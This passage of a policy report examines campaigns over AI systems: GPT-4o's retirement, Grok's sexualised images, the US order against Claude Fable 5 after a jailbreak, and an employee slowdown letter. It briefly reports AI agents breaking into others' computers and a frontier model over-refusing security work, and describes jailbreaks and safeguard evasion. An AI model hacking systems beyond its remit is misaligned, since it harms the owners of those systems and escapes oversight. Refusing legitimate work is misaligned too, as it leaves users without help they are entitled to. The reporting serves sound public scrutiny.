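| People who lost access | Most ChatGPT users | Paying users who still chose the model |
| Substitute | GPT-5, on its first day | GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, with adjustable warmth |
| Known harm | Press reports of delusions | 13 consolidated lawsuits |
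| Result | Restored for paying users | Retired |

OpenAI had more to lose in August than in February. In August, everyone who opened ChatGPT got the new model at once, and a fault in the system that selected between versions of GPT-5 made the model look worse than it was. By February, users had had weeks to try the substitutes. Those who liked them had switched, leaving a smaller and more committed group to protest.

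That group had little financial power. The petition campaign eventually drew 23,689 supporters. If all had been paying $20 a month and cancelled, OpenAI would have lost about $5.7 million a year, a small sum for a company with hundreds of millions of users. Some subscribers paid more, and others may have cancelled without signing, but the loss would have to be many times larger to make much difference.

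The lawsuits gave OpenAI a reason to remove GPT-4o that it did not mention in its announcement. People briefed on the decision told the Journal that in internal meetings officials had called the model's potential for harm difficult to contain. Lawyers for the plaintiffs credited their suits with pushing the company to act. That is plausible, but OpenAI might have retired the model without being sued, because it was worried about harm or because it wanted to stop maintaining a product that few people used. OpenAI had a legal reason to emphasise low usage in public, because admitting that the model was dangerous could have helped the plaintiffs.

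Two events cannot show which of these differences decided the outcome, because they all changed together. If OpenAI had faced the same lawsuits but had no good substitute, it might have kept the model with stronger safeguards. The second decision also depended on the first, because OpenAI had spent the months between them building warmer models and planning how to announce the removal. The comparison does show that a louder protest is not enough to succeed.

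The dispute over ChatGPT's Standard voice may be a similar case. In November 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire the voice on 11 December, having already spared it once. Users said the replacement had weaker memory and less personality, according to SEXTECHGUIDE's *ChatGPT users petition OpenAI to spare 'Standard' voice for a second time* (2026). On 7 December they were still asking for a second reprieve. If they fail, the outcome would fit the GPT-4o pattern, but the evidence would still come from only one company.

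### What the users achieved

The August reversal is strong evidence of consumer influence. OpenAI changed its decision within days, and its leaders cited users' complaints as the reason. GPT-5's technical faults added to the anger, but OpenAI could have fixed them without bringing back GPT-4o. However, the restored access lasted only six months and excluded people with free accounts.

The users failed to change the decision in February, but they may have influenced later ones. OpenAI gave 90 days' notice before removing its o3 model from ChatGPT and 30 days' notice for GPT-4.5, according to its *Model release notes*, though it did not say that complaints about GPT-4o were the reason. The users probably had their most lasting effect on the personality of later models, where OpenAI did credit their feedback. This also hurt their campaign, because each improvement made it easier for OpenAI to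 argue that nobody needed the old model.

Public pressure to keep a contested system can arise faster than pressure to remove it. Subscribers noticed the loss of GPT-4o immediately and could complain in the same online forums. People it may have harmed were scattered, and some were dead or still deluded, so much of the pressure on their behalf came later, through families, support groups and lawyers. A company that responds only to its loudest customers may keep a harmful product for too long. But the subscribers knew things about their own lives that OpenAI could not learn from its usage figures, and a longer transition would have met many of their complaints without keeping the model indefinitely.

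Publishing the weights would have been a much larger concession than restoring access, because OpenAI could no longer have redirected risky conversations or shut the model down later.

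## Grok: the campaign against sexualised images

The harm from Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, was public from the start, unlike the harm attributed to GPT-4o. In late December 2025, users of the social network X, which xAI owned, began asking Grok to undress real people, including children, in photographs. Grok's account posted the results where anyone could see them. X restricted the feature twice in the next few weeks.

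### How the images spread

People had been using Grok to put women in bikinis since at least May 2025. The practice took off on 29 December, after X launched a feature for editing any posted image with one click. Two days later, Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) counted 311,762 images from Grok's account in the nine days before Musk's post and more than 4.4 million in the next nine. His post probably contributed to the increase, but the new feature was already popular before he posted.

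Many victims complained on X. Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, reported that users had sexualised photos of her, including one from her childhood. *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) quoted a Grok-generated post that contained an admission of "lapses in safeguards" and a promise of urgent fixes. A chatbot's post is poor evidence of what its company has decided, and xAI answered journalists with an automatic message, "Legacy Media Lies".

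X also had a commercial reason to leave the feature unchanged. On 6 January its head of product announced that engagement was the highest in the company's history, without mentioning the images.

### Counting the images

On 5 January, the Paris nonprofit AI Forensics published *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), which found that 53% of about 20,000 Grok images collected from 25 December to 1 January showed people in minimal clothing. Two days later, Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reported that the deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh had counted about 6,700 sexualised images an hour over 24 hours.

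The best-known estimate is that Grok posted about 3 million sexualised images between 29 December and 8 January, including about 23,000 of children. It comes from *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026), published on 22 January by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that studies online abuse. The centre drew a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images Grok posted in that period. An AI tool classified 12,995 of them (65%) as sexualised. Using AI and then checking by eye, researchers found 101 sexualised images of people who were clearly under 18. The centre scaled up these counts to estimate the totals.

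Sampling error adds little uncertainty to the larger estimate, which has a 95% confidence interval of about 2.97 million to 3.03 million. The estimate for children is based on only 101 images, so its interval is proportionally much wider, from roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

Mistakes by the AI tool could matter more. The centre reported an F1 score of 95% for the tool. This score combines the share of flagged images that really were sexualised with the share of all sexualised images that the tool flagged. If both were 95%, the wrongly flagged images would offset the missed ones, and the estimated total would be about right. If they were 92% and 98% respectively, the F1 score would be almost the same, but the true total would be about 2.8 million.

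The total also depends on the centre's definition of a sexualised image, which covered anyone in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothes. The centre did not look at users' requests or the original photos, so its count could include a woman's edits of her own holiday pictures. The estimate of 3 million sexualised images therefore does not show how many were made without consent.

Conger and colleagues made a lower estimate for the New York Times. They used one AI model to find women in 525,000 images from the first week of January and another to judge whether the images were sexual, and checked a selection by hand. They concluded that at least 41% of the 4.4 million images, or 1.8 million, were sexualised pictures of women. Different definitions could explain much of the gap, since the Times left out men and children and tried to be conservative. Both estimates imply abuse on an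 enormous scale, even if a large share of the people pictured had consented.

### Which pressure came before which change

| Pressure in January 2026 | Change that followed |
|---|---|
| 2 to 8 January: victims' complaints, press coverage and the first counts; French ministers report the images to prosecutors; Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, questions X | 8 or 9 January: only paying users can ask Grok's account for images |
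| 9 to 14 January: Britain's prime minister raises the possibility of a ban; Indonesia and Malaysia block Grok; Ofcom and California's attorney general open investigations | 14 January: X says Grok's account will no longer put real people in revealing clothes |
| 16 January: the Philippines blocks Grok | By 21 January: xAI promises to remove specific tools |
| Exact dates unknown: Apple threatens to remove the Grok app | xAI submits a version that Apple accepts |

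When X introduced the first limit, it had faced bad publicity and official warnings but no penalties. No country had blocked Grok, and Ofcom had not opened a formal case. The limit greatly reduced the number of images, according to Conger and colleagues. However, paying users could still digitally undress people, as Futurism (2026) recorded in a running log, and free users could do so with X's editing button or Grok's separate app and website.

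Governments probably had more to do with the second limit. In the five days before it, two countries blocked Grok and Ofcom started an investigation that could end in a large fine. X also blocked the feature where it was illegal, according to Particle's *Estimate Puts Grok’s Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days*. A woman would object to such a picture whether or not her country bans it, so this limit suggests that the company worried more about legal risk than about the moral case against the images.

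The blocks ended quickly. The Philippines restored access after five days, Malaysia on 23 January after X announced more safeguards, and Indonesia on 1 February.

### Pressure through the app stores

Apple and Google decide which apps people can easily install on most phones. If they remove an app, people can no longer download or update it from the app store, although they can still visit its website. On 14 January a coalition of 28 groups asked Apple to remove Grok and X, because Grok was part of X as well as a separate app. The letter, published by the American women's rights group UltraViolet as *Coalition of 28 Digital Rights, Child Safety, and Women’s Rights Organizations* (2026), argued that Grok was breaking Apple's rules. UltraViolet also published a matching letter to Google.

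Three Democratic senators made the same request that month. In a press release from Senator Ron Wyden's office, *Wyden, Markey and Luján Urge Apple and Google to Remove X*, they warned that inaction would undermine the companies' claims, "in public and in court", that app stores are safer than direct downloads. The argument was shrewd because Apple and Google use those claims to defend their control over what people install.

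Apple said nothing publicly, but on 30 January it wrote to the senators, and NBC News obtained the letter in April. According to 9to5Mac, Apple had contacted the teams behind X and Grok after receiving complaints and seeing news coverage, and had demanded a plan for better moderation. It rejected xAI's first update because the changes "didn't go far enough". According to MacTech's *Apple threatened to remove Grok from the App Store over sexualized deepfakes* (2026), Apple then decided that X had largely fixed its violations but Grok had not, so it rejected Grok again and warned that it could remove the app. Apple approved a later version.

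MacRumors' *Apple Threatened to Pull Grok From App Store Over Sexualized Images* (2026) gives Apple too much credit by calling it the instigator of the changes. It is unclear whether Apple contacted X before the first limit. Apple also had a reason to present itself as tough, because it was writing to senators who had accused it of doing nothing. Still, Apple's threat is the best explanation for any improvement in the separate Grok app, which X's January limits did not cover.

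The coalition did not get either app removed. In May a larger group of 55 organisations, led by UltraViolet's political arm, asked state attorneys general to take legal action against Apple and Google over the dozens of other "nudify" apps in their stores, according to EPIC (2026), a privacy group that joined them.

### A nonprofit's court order

Offlimits, a Dutch centre on online sexual abuse, decided that regulators were moving too slowly and, together with a victim support fund, took X and xAI to court. On 26 March the Amsterdam District Court ordered the companies to stop producing sexualised images of people without their consent. *Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-generated Sexual Abuse Content* (Jahangir, 2026) called the order the first binding European injunction of this kind against an AI image generator.

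The companies argued that their terms of service already prohibited such images and that they had taken measures to block them. Offlimits tested this shortly before the hearing and was able to make a video of an undressed person with Grok, according to The Brussels Times' *Court bans Grok from publishing deepfake nudes without consent*. The judges concluded there was reasonable doubt that the safeguards worked.

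The order protects people living in the Netherlands. Offlimits (2026) argued that it applied worldwide in practice, because Grok does not check where the person in a photo lives. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the judges also barred X from offering Grok's image feature on its platform while people could still misuse it, and required both companies to tell Offlimits in writing how they had complied. The penalty is €100,000 a day, up to €10 million. A company as rich as Musk's could afford that, so the ban may be the greater threat.

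### Whether the restrictions worked

The limits of 14 January had gaps from the start. Conger and colleagues found that Grok's account mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The app and website still produced sexual images in private. X was also slow to remove what Grok had already posted. On 15 January, 29% of the images of children in the Center for Countering Digital Hate's sample were still online, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*.

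By 19 March xAI had also limited image generation on the app and website to subscribers. In June, IBTimes UK reported that Grok's platform was still hosting explicit images (*Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*, 2026). In September the Canadian Centre for Child Protection found that Grok was still generating banned content (Hutchinson, *X continues to host CSAM content*, 2026).

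These tests show that determined users could get past the safeguards, but not how often they did. A researcher who gets one forbidden image after 200 attempts has found a fault, but the safeguard may have stopped most people. To measure the remaining harm, someone would have to repeat the January counts, but private images made in the app are much harder to count than public posts.

Outsiders who study X also take a risk. X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate in 2023 over earlier research on hate speech. A judge dismissed the suit, but an appeal was pending in January 2026. *Saturday Rewind* (Klasfeld, 2026) reports that the US government has sanctioned the centre's head, Imran Ahmed. The German nonprofit AlgorithmWatch says that X blocked its research into sexualised images (Marsh, *Sexualized images on X*).

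### xAI's defence and the free-speech objection

In November 2026 the company blamed its users, saying that those who made sexual images of minors had deliberately broken its terms and worked "aggressively to circumvent our safeguards". It said it had acted promptly to tighten those safeguards. *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* (Dupré, 2026) quotes the statement and notes that xAI sued one of these users in July.

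In January, many users needed only a short public request, such as "put her in a bikini", to get sexualised images from Grok, though some surely did try to get around the safeguards. xAI's reports to the American centre that collects tips about child abuse images have not helped much with prosecuting offenders. The centre said more than 90% of them were unusable because they lacked key information.

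Musk said on 14 January that he knew of "literally zero" naked images of minors made by Grok. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's figures do not disprove this, because its definition of sexualised images included children in swimwear or underwear. But AI Forensics had examined 800 images and videos made with Grok's app and website, and found that nearly a tenth appeared to show very young people in sexual activity.

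Musk also accused the British government of wanting "any excuse for censorship" after the prime minister, Keir Starmer, refused to rule out banning X. This is a reasonable objection to restricting the whole platform. Banning X, or removing it from app stores as the 28 groups wanted, would make it harder for millions of people to share lawful opinions because of what others did with one feature. Indonesia and Malaysia avoided most of this problem by blocking only Grok.

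The free-expression argument is much less convincing as a defence of the feature itself. A rule against undressing real people in images would stop some satire, such as a picture of a politician in swimming trunks, but users could still mock the politician in words or cartoons. The feature can also limit victims' free expression, since a woman who expects strangers to undress her in every photo she posts may stop posting.

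### Investigations and lawsuits in late 2026

Regulators who moved quickly in January had reached few conclusions by December. On 15 January, Ofcom called X's new limits "a welcome development" but continued its investigation (Ofcom, 2026). In February it decided that xAI was outside its jurisdiction (Digital Policy Alert, 2026), so its case covers Grok on X but not the separate app. In October it narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026) gives no finding yet, but Ofcom could fine X up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

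The European Commission had not decided its own case by 3 December, though a separate EU ban on AI tools that digitally undress people took effect that week. Vergnolle (2026) found in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* that none of X's three annual risk reports had assessed Grok and that one had rated the spread of child abuse material a "low risk item". She also described intense American pressure on Europe to relax enforcement. Canada's privacy commissioner had concluded in June that Grok broke the country's privacy law.

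In the United States, three Tennessee teenagers sued in March over images that a Grok user had made from photos of them. A survivor of child abuse sued in September, alleging that Grok had used photos of her to generate new illegal images (Robins-Early, 2026, *Child sexual abuse survivor alleges Elon Musk’s AI chatbot used photos*). In November, Oregon and Virginia sued SpaceX, which now owns xAI. They allege that the company deliberately gave Grok weak safeguards to attract users. If the states prove this, the company will find it much harder to blame users for the images.

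### What the campaign achieved

Outside pressure almost certainly caused the January restrictions, though the company did not credit any critic for them. It had shown little sign of wanting to restrict the feature before then. Musk had been joking about the images, and X had record traffic.

The estimate of 3 million images appeared eight days after the second limit, so it cannot have led to either limit. The 28 groups sent their letters on the day of the second limit, which was probably too late to affect it. Victims, journalists and the first researchers are more likely to have influenced the limits, because they made the abuse known before governments acted. Ofcom cited "widespread reports" when it opened its case, and Apple cited complaints and news coverage.

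Most of this influence was therefore indirect, through institutions that could fine the company, block its chatbot or remove its app. The main exception is Offlimits, which won an enforceable order itself without having to wait for a regulator. It helped the campaigners that anyone could see the harm and trace it to one company, and studies of other campaigns also find this to be an advantage.

The campaign's results have only partly lasted. X kept limits on what Grok's account would post, but the September findings show that Grok could still produce the kind of images that prompted the campaign.

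## Claude Fable 5: security experts against a government order

Unlike the campaigners against Grok, who wanted governments to restrict an AI system, more than 100 security experts wrote to the US government in June 2026 asking it to lift a restriction it had just imposed. The Commerce Department had barred foreigners from using Anthropic's two most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic had responded by withdrawing both from all customers. The department lifted the ban 18 days later, but the experts' letter was probably only a minor reason.

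### The limited release of Mythos

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that the company decided not to sell it to the public. It gave about 50 organisations access so they could repair important software before attackers got a comparable model. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists Amazon's cloud business, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the first partners. By June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

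Anthropic chose the partners itself. Some outsiders supported the restriction. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, the software developer Willison (2026) accepted that the industry needed time to prepare. Others wanted the government to have a say in such decisions. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026) proposed reviewing developers rather than individual models, because a system's abilities also depend on the software and computing power around the model. On 18 May more than 60 allies of President Trump, including Steve Bannon, urged him to test and approve the most powerful models before release. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that most people in the White House still preferred light regulation.

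Officials were already becoming more involved. In the spring the White House opposed a plan to give about 70 more organisations access to Mythos. In June Anthropic gave access to about 150 more, after working with the government and others for several weeks. On 2 June Trump signed an executive order on AI security. It called for a voluntary process in which developers would let officials examine a frontier model for up to 30 days before releasing it to trusted partners. Just Security pointed out that the order did not create a compulsory licence, and that Trump could not lawfully have created one unless existing law or a new act of Congress allowed it.

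### From launch to withdrawal and back

A week later, Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable 5 had much stronger safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected partners. A source close to Anthropic said the company had told the government about the launch several times and that nobody had objected.

Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a jailbreak, which is a way to get a model to do something its safeguards should block. Amazon told Anthropic about it. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else, according to Fortune (2026). *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) reported that at least five other companies contacted officials that evening or the next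 morning.

On 12 June, officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, according to the company. Anthropic's Dario Amodei asked for more time and information but did not agree. At 5:21 that afternoon, the company received an order from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The order required it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, with civil and criminal penalties for disobeying, according to News Times (2026).

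Under US export law, sharing controlled technology with a foreigner can count as an export even if that person is in the United States. The order therefore covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced that the company would have to disable the models for everyone. Anthropic later explained that it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time. The government had used an export rule to get the complete withdrawal Anthropic had refused a few hours earlier.

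| 2026 | What happened | Who could use the models afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic launches both models | The public could use Fable, and selected partners could use Mythos |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department issues its order | No customers |
| 14 June | Security experts publish their letter | No customers |
| 26 June | The department partly lifts the controls | More than 100 US companies and agencies could use Mythos |
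| 30 June | The department lifts the controls on both models | No immediate change |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores access to Fable | The public could use Fable, and approved organisations could use Mythos |

### What the experts argued

Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised the open letter to Lutnick and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. He and the other signatories argued that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders" without reducing any real risk.

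Stamos explained the reasoning in Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026). Officials seemed most alarmed that Fable could write a proof of concept, which is code showing that a flaw is exploitable. Such code helps attackers, but defenders also need it to understand the flaw and check that a fix works. Only the Mythos models could turn proofs of concept into complete attacks without human help, according to Stamos, and the public had never had access to those models.

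The signatories also denied that Fable gave attackers anything new. They wrote that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, older Claude models and the Chinese model Kimi 2.7 could find similar flaws. This is the marginal-risk argument that supporters of open weights used in 2024, applied to a closed model.

The security experts' last argument was about how the government made its decision. Defense One (2026) reported that they wanted regulators to consult industry and academics, make rules democratically, enforce them openly and give companies time to fix problems. SC Media reported that they also wanted rules to be based on scientific evidence and to restrict models no more than public safety required.

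The first two arguments partly conflict, because if GPT-5.5 can do the same work, defenders could switch to it and lose little. Zack Korman, a founder of an AI security company, accused the signatories of contradicting themselves and noted that most defenders could not use Mythos anyway. The signatories could answer that Fable was better at programming in general, even if the jailbreak revealed nothing special. In that case, the withdrawal would still hurt defenders, though less than the letter suggested. Davi Ottenheimer, a security veteran who opposed the order, criticised some signatories for playing down Mythos's hacking abilities after describing them as a threat.

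### Who signed

Reports give different numbers of signatories because the letter stayed open for new signatures. Axios counted more than 40 on the evening of 14 June. Kahn (2026) reported about 100 the next day, and SC Media soon afterwards counted 126. At least 26 of the 126 were current or former heads of security, and 21 were chief executives.

Many signatories had a commercial interest in the outcome. Stamos worked for Corridor, a security start-up. Others came from security companies such as Sophos and Veracode, which could lose business if the best tools for finding flaws became unavailable or unpredictable. Employees of Google and Nvidia, both early Mythos partners, signed too. But Google also sells models that compete with Claude, so it might have gained customers while Fable was unavailable.

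Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, was closer to Anthropic than most because the company had asked her, before the order, to assess Amazon's report. *The White House Is Ratcheting Up Its War Against Anthropic* reports that she said Anthropic was not paying her. She had read the report, so her opinion carried more weight than that of signatories who knew it only second-hand.

According to an unnamed source quoted by Axios and cited by Kahn, the administration regarded Moussouris as a "radical Democrat", and Anthropic's decision to consult her may also have helped provoke the order. Chris Krebs, whom Trump had dismissed as head of cybersecurity during his first term, had publicly vouched for her analysis.

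### The government's case

Officials thought Anthropic had failed to take a warning seriously. A White House official said the National Security Agency had checked Amazon's findings, according to *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026). David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, claimed that Amodei had refused to fix the problem. In FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, sources said the government had told Anthropic that Fable would be the first test of the June executive order. A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to fix anything and said officials had given it no details.

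The administration may have had another reason. Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, reported that officials suspected a group linked to China had used Mythos. An export control makes more sense as a response to Chinese access than to a jailbreak, which Americans could also use. But Anthropic said the White House had not mentioned Chinese access in their discussions, and Lutnick gave no reason in his order.

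The experts judged the danger by what Amazon had extracted from Fable, which was ordinary. Officials worried more about what someone else might extract later, because Fable contained the same model as Mythos and only its safeguards kept the public from using the rest of its abilities. An administration official told Axios that other companies' models were not comparable threats because they fell short of Mythos. Anthropic had made this argument easier by telling the public in April how dangerous Mythos was.

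Anthropic expected that somebody would eventually find a universal jailbreak, which unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities. It relied on several safeguards together, including monitoring that could detect misuse and stop it quickly. It also warned that if governments withdrew a model whenever someone found a narrow jailbreak, no leading company could release anything new. That was a good objection to the order, although the government could still reasonably demand a fix.

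The public evidence mostly supports the experts on the jailbreak itself. Officials told FOX Business that it unlocked Mythos's full hacking abilities, but Moussouris found nothing like that in Amazon's report. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that several less capable models had found the same flaws, and that all eight models the company tested could reproduce the one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but the government never published evidence against it.

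### Why the government reversed its decision

Lutnick gave his reasons in two letters to Anthropic. On 26 June he cited "significant progress" in their talks, appropriate safeguards and the company's commitment to work with officials on future releases, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June he mentioned promises to look for security risks and report malicious activity, 9to5Mac reported. The reports of these letters do not mention the security experts.

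Anthropic made substantial concessions. It trained a new classifier, a small AI system that checks requests and answers, which blocked the method Amazon had found in more than 99% of cases. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside official testers, and computing power for research. Some of this continued earlier cooperation, but the company described it as a considerable expansion.

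The new classifier is also evidence against the letter's influence. Moussouris had argued that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour and that any attempt would make Fable worse for defenders. If the experts had persuaded the government of this, it could have lifted the order without asking for a fix. Instead, Anthropic added the classifier and admitted that Fable would now refuse more harmless programming requests.

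Even a fairly accurate classifier can block far more defenders than attackers. Suppose 10,000 people a day ask a model to check code, and ten of them are attackers while the rest are defenders. A classifier that blocks 99% of the attackers and 5% of the defenders will stop about ten attackers and 500 defenders. Fable passes blocked requests to an older model, so those defenders get a weaker answer instead of none. Whether the classifier is worthwhile depends on how much harm the ten attackers could have done and whether they can get the same help elsewhere.

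Daily negotiations led to the reversal. Tom Brown, one of Anthropic's founders, and Sarah Heck, its head of external affairs, led them for the company, and two of its senior security researchers flew to Washington. WIRED's *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House Over Claude Fable* (2026) reported that Lutnick joined by phone from a summit in France. Both sides had reasons to settle. The government wanted cooperation on later models, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, observed that investors would worry about a company whose products the government could switch off.

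Legal doubts may have added to the pressure on the government. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called it unprecedented to apply export law to the mere use of a model. An essay in the Harvard Law Review called the export rules a "strained fit", partly because answers a model has not yet written hardly count as technology released to a foreigner.

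On 18 June two Democratic and two Republican members of the House of Representatives sent Lutnick 12 questions. They asked for the evidence of a military intelligence risk and whether the department had skipped a required consultation process (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the "Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). They also asked whether models still on sale had the same ability, which was one of the experts' main points. They wanted answers by 26 June, which was also the day Lutnick partly lifted the controls.

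The coincidence of dates is weak evidence, since the talks had their own schedule. Lutnick also reserved the right to reimpose controls, so he did not concede that they were unlawful. The new safeguards and commitments best explain the reversal, because the government had asked for them and named them when it lifted the controls. The legal questions probably made a long dispute less attractive, and the experts' letter may have done the same by showing that the order had respectable critics.

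### GPT-5.6 and the government's list of users

The Fable dispute also affected OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a short list of government-approved partners. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) attributes this to pressure from the administration. OpenAI said such reviews were not sustainable. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) concluded that the voluntary programme had in practice become a compulsory approval system.

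In April, Anthropic chose who could use Mythos. By the end of June, the Commerce Department was approving a list of users for Mythos 5 and could change it at any time. This gave officials power over which companies got the best tools first. A government can weigh threats a company doesn't know about, and it has less reason to favour paying customers. But it can also reward political friends, and a defender left off the list has no obvious way to appeal.

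Officials finished the rules for reviewing new models by 1 August. On 4 August they showed the rules to selected companies but said they would not publish them, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Reporters learned a few details, including the exemption for American open-weight models. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relayed a report that officials had also told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models for the Commerce Department, to stop publishing its reviews for the time being.

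Senators complained that month that uncertainty about what the government would object to was hurting security work. The *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), from Sen. Schiff's office, describes a frontier model that refused so many requests that cyberattack investigators could not make meaningful use of it. The senators feared that the uncertainty was leading American companies to make their models too cautious, and that customers might turn to Chinese models. The security experts had given a similar warning in June.

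### The campaign to publish the rules

On 7 August, Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that opposes abuses of government power, requested the rules under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to many government records. It sued in early September to enforce the request.

Twenty-eight groups sent Trump a letter on 9 September, organised by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the Center for Democracy & Technology. They wanted the government to publish the standards, requirements and structure of the reviews, though they accepted that it might need to keep some parts secret. They argued that secrecy would favour the largest companies, which had seen the rules, over smaller developers, which had not. They also thought Congress needed to see the rules to write good laws.

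The coalition was unusually broad. In *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*, Gold (2026) noted that it included conservative groups such as Americans for Prosperity and consumer groups such as Public Citizen. Other members included Fight for the Future and the National Fair Housing Alliance, which had signed the 2024 letter for open weights, and the Alliance for Secure AI, which two months later sued with Public Citizen to stop companies from building more capable models. These groups disagreed about how freely AI should spread, but they agreed that the government should not decide in secret.

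In mid-September the government sent Protect Democracy 132 pages. In *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, Marcus (2026) expresses surprise at the quick reply but finds that it revealed very little. Protect Democracy then narrowed its request to the rules, their legal basis, the list of trusted partners and the terms for companies that joined a related information-sharing scheme.

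Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reported that the government refused on 30 October to release any of the 30 records it had found, which totalled 60 pages and included the seven-page set of rules. The government argued that publishing classified parts could cause "grave damage to national security", and that other records contained legal advice or confidential business information. As of 6 November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on these reasons.

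Secrecy is easiest to defend for the partners' names, since a thief who wanted a new model would know whom to attack if the names were public. There is less reason to hide every line of rules that officials had already shown to several competing companies. Developers need to know which tests apply and how long they take, and the government could probably publish that without revealing how to cheat on them.

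The lawsuit did produce a list of the withheld records, which the government had to provide to justify its refusal. According to the list, 28 of the records were messages to AI companies naming partners whom officials had cleared to use a model before its general release. The earliest dated from 25 June, so officials were choosing users five weeks before they finished writing the rules for doing so.

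### Whether the experts made a difference

The government changed its decision 16 days after the experts' letter, but it gave other reasons, and those reasons fit what happened. Anthropic had also made the letter's main technical argument two days before Stamos published the letter. The experts made that argument more credible by supporting it from outside the company. The House members' question about other models suggests that the argument reached Congress, although they may have heard it from Anthropic or the press.

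The experts got the immediate result they wanted, as Fable returned and stayed available for longer than it had been banned. They failed to get open rules based on published evidence. Less than two months after their letter, the government had adopted a secret process and was approving the users of some new models. That was closer to what 60 Trump allies had requested in May, but the allies' letter probably did not cause it either, because Mythos had already alarmed officials, who then learned from the Fable dispute how much power they had.

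The campaign to get the rules published has not changed the government's decision. But Protect Democracy's lawsuit has achieved more than the coalition's letter, because it forced officials to respond and to describe what they were withholding.

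## Pacing the Frontier: AI company employees ask for a slowdown

The security experts who defended Fable 5 could only advise the government. Employees of AI companies have more leverage, because a company cannot train its next model without them. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 of them signed a letter asking the US government to help find ways to slow AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training that summer, and in November Anthropic announced that it had postponed its next model. Besides the letter, the companies had another reason to slow down, because their own AI agents had been breaking into other people's computers.

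### Why companies listen to their staff

Few people know how to train a frontier model, and companies compete to hire them. An employee who resigns takes years of experience with them, often to a rival. After OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft, and he was back as chief executive within five days. The employees were not campaigning for caution, but their threat showed how quickly a board can give way when almost everyone might leave. One resignation does much less damage to a company with thousands of employees.

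Recruits have some of the same power. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei recalls that when new employees had chosen Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asked them to give that reason to the companies they had turned down. He writes that once a few candidates had done this, those companies nearly always became more interested in the practice. Amodei is defending his own strategy. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) worries that applicants may praise a practice mainly to show they would fit in at Anthropic.

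Employees also know things that outsiders do not, such as which tests a model failed and whether anyone had time to fix the problem. Confidentiality agreements often stop them from telling the public. An employee who objects alone cannot know how many colleagues agree, and a joint letter helps them find out. When hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees opposed the US military's demands on AI companies, they wrote that the pressure would work only if "none of us know where the others stand", according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*.

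### Maven, Nimbus and the right to warn

In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used Google's AI to analyse drone footage. About a dozen resigned. In June Google told staff it would not renew the contract, which expired the following year, and a week later it published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons. The employees deserve most of the credit, because Google had hoped for more military work and had no other obvious reason to give it up. But the Pentagon continued the programme with other contractors, and Google dropped its ban on building AI for weapons in February 2025.

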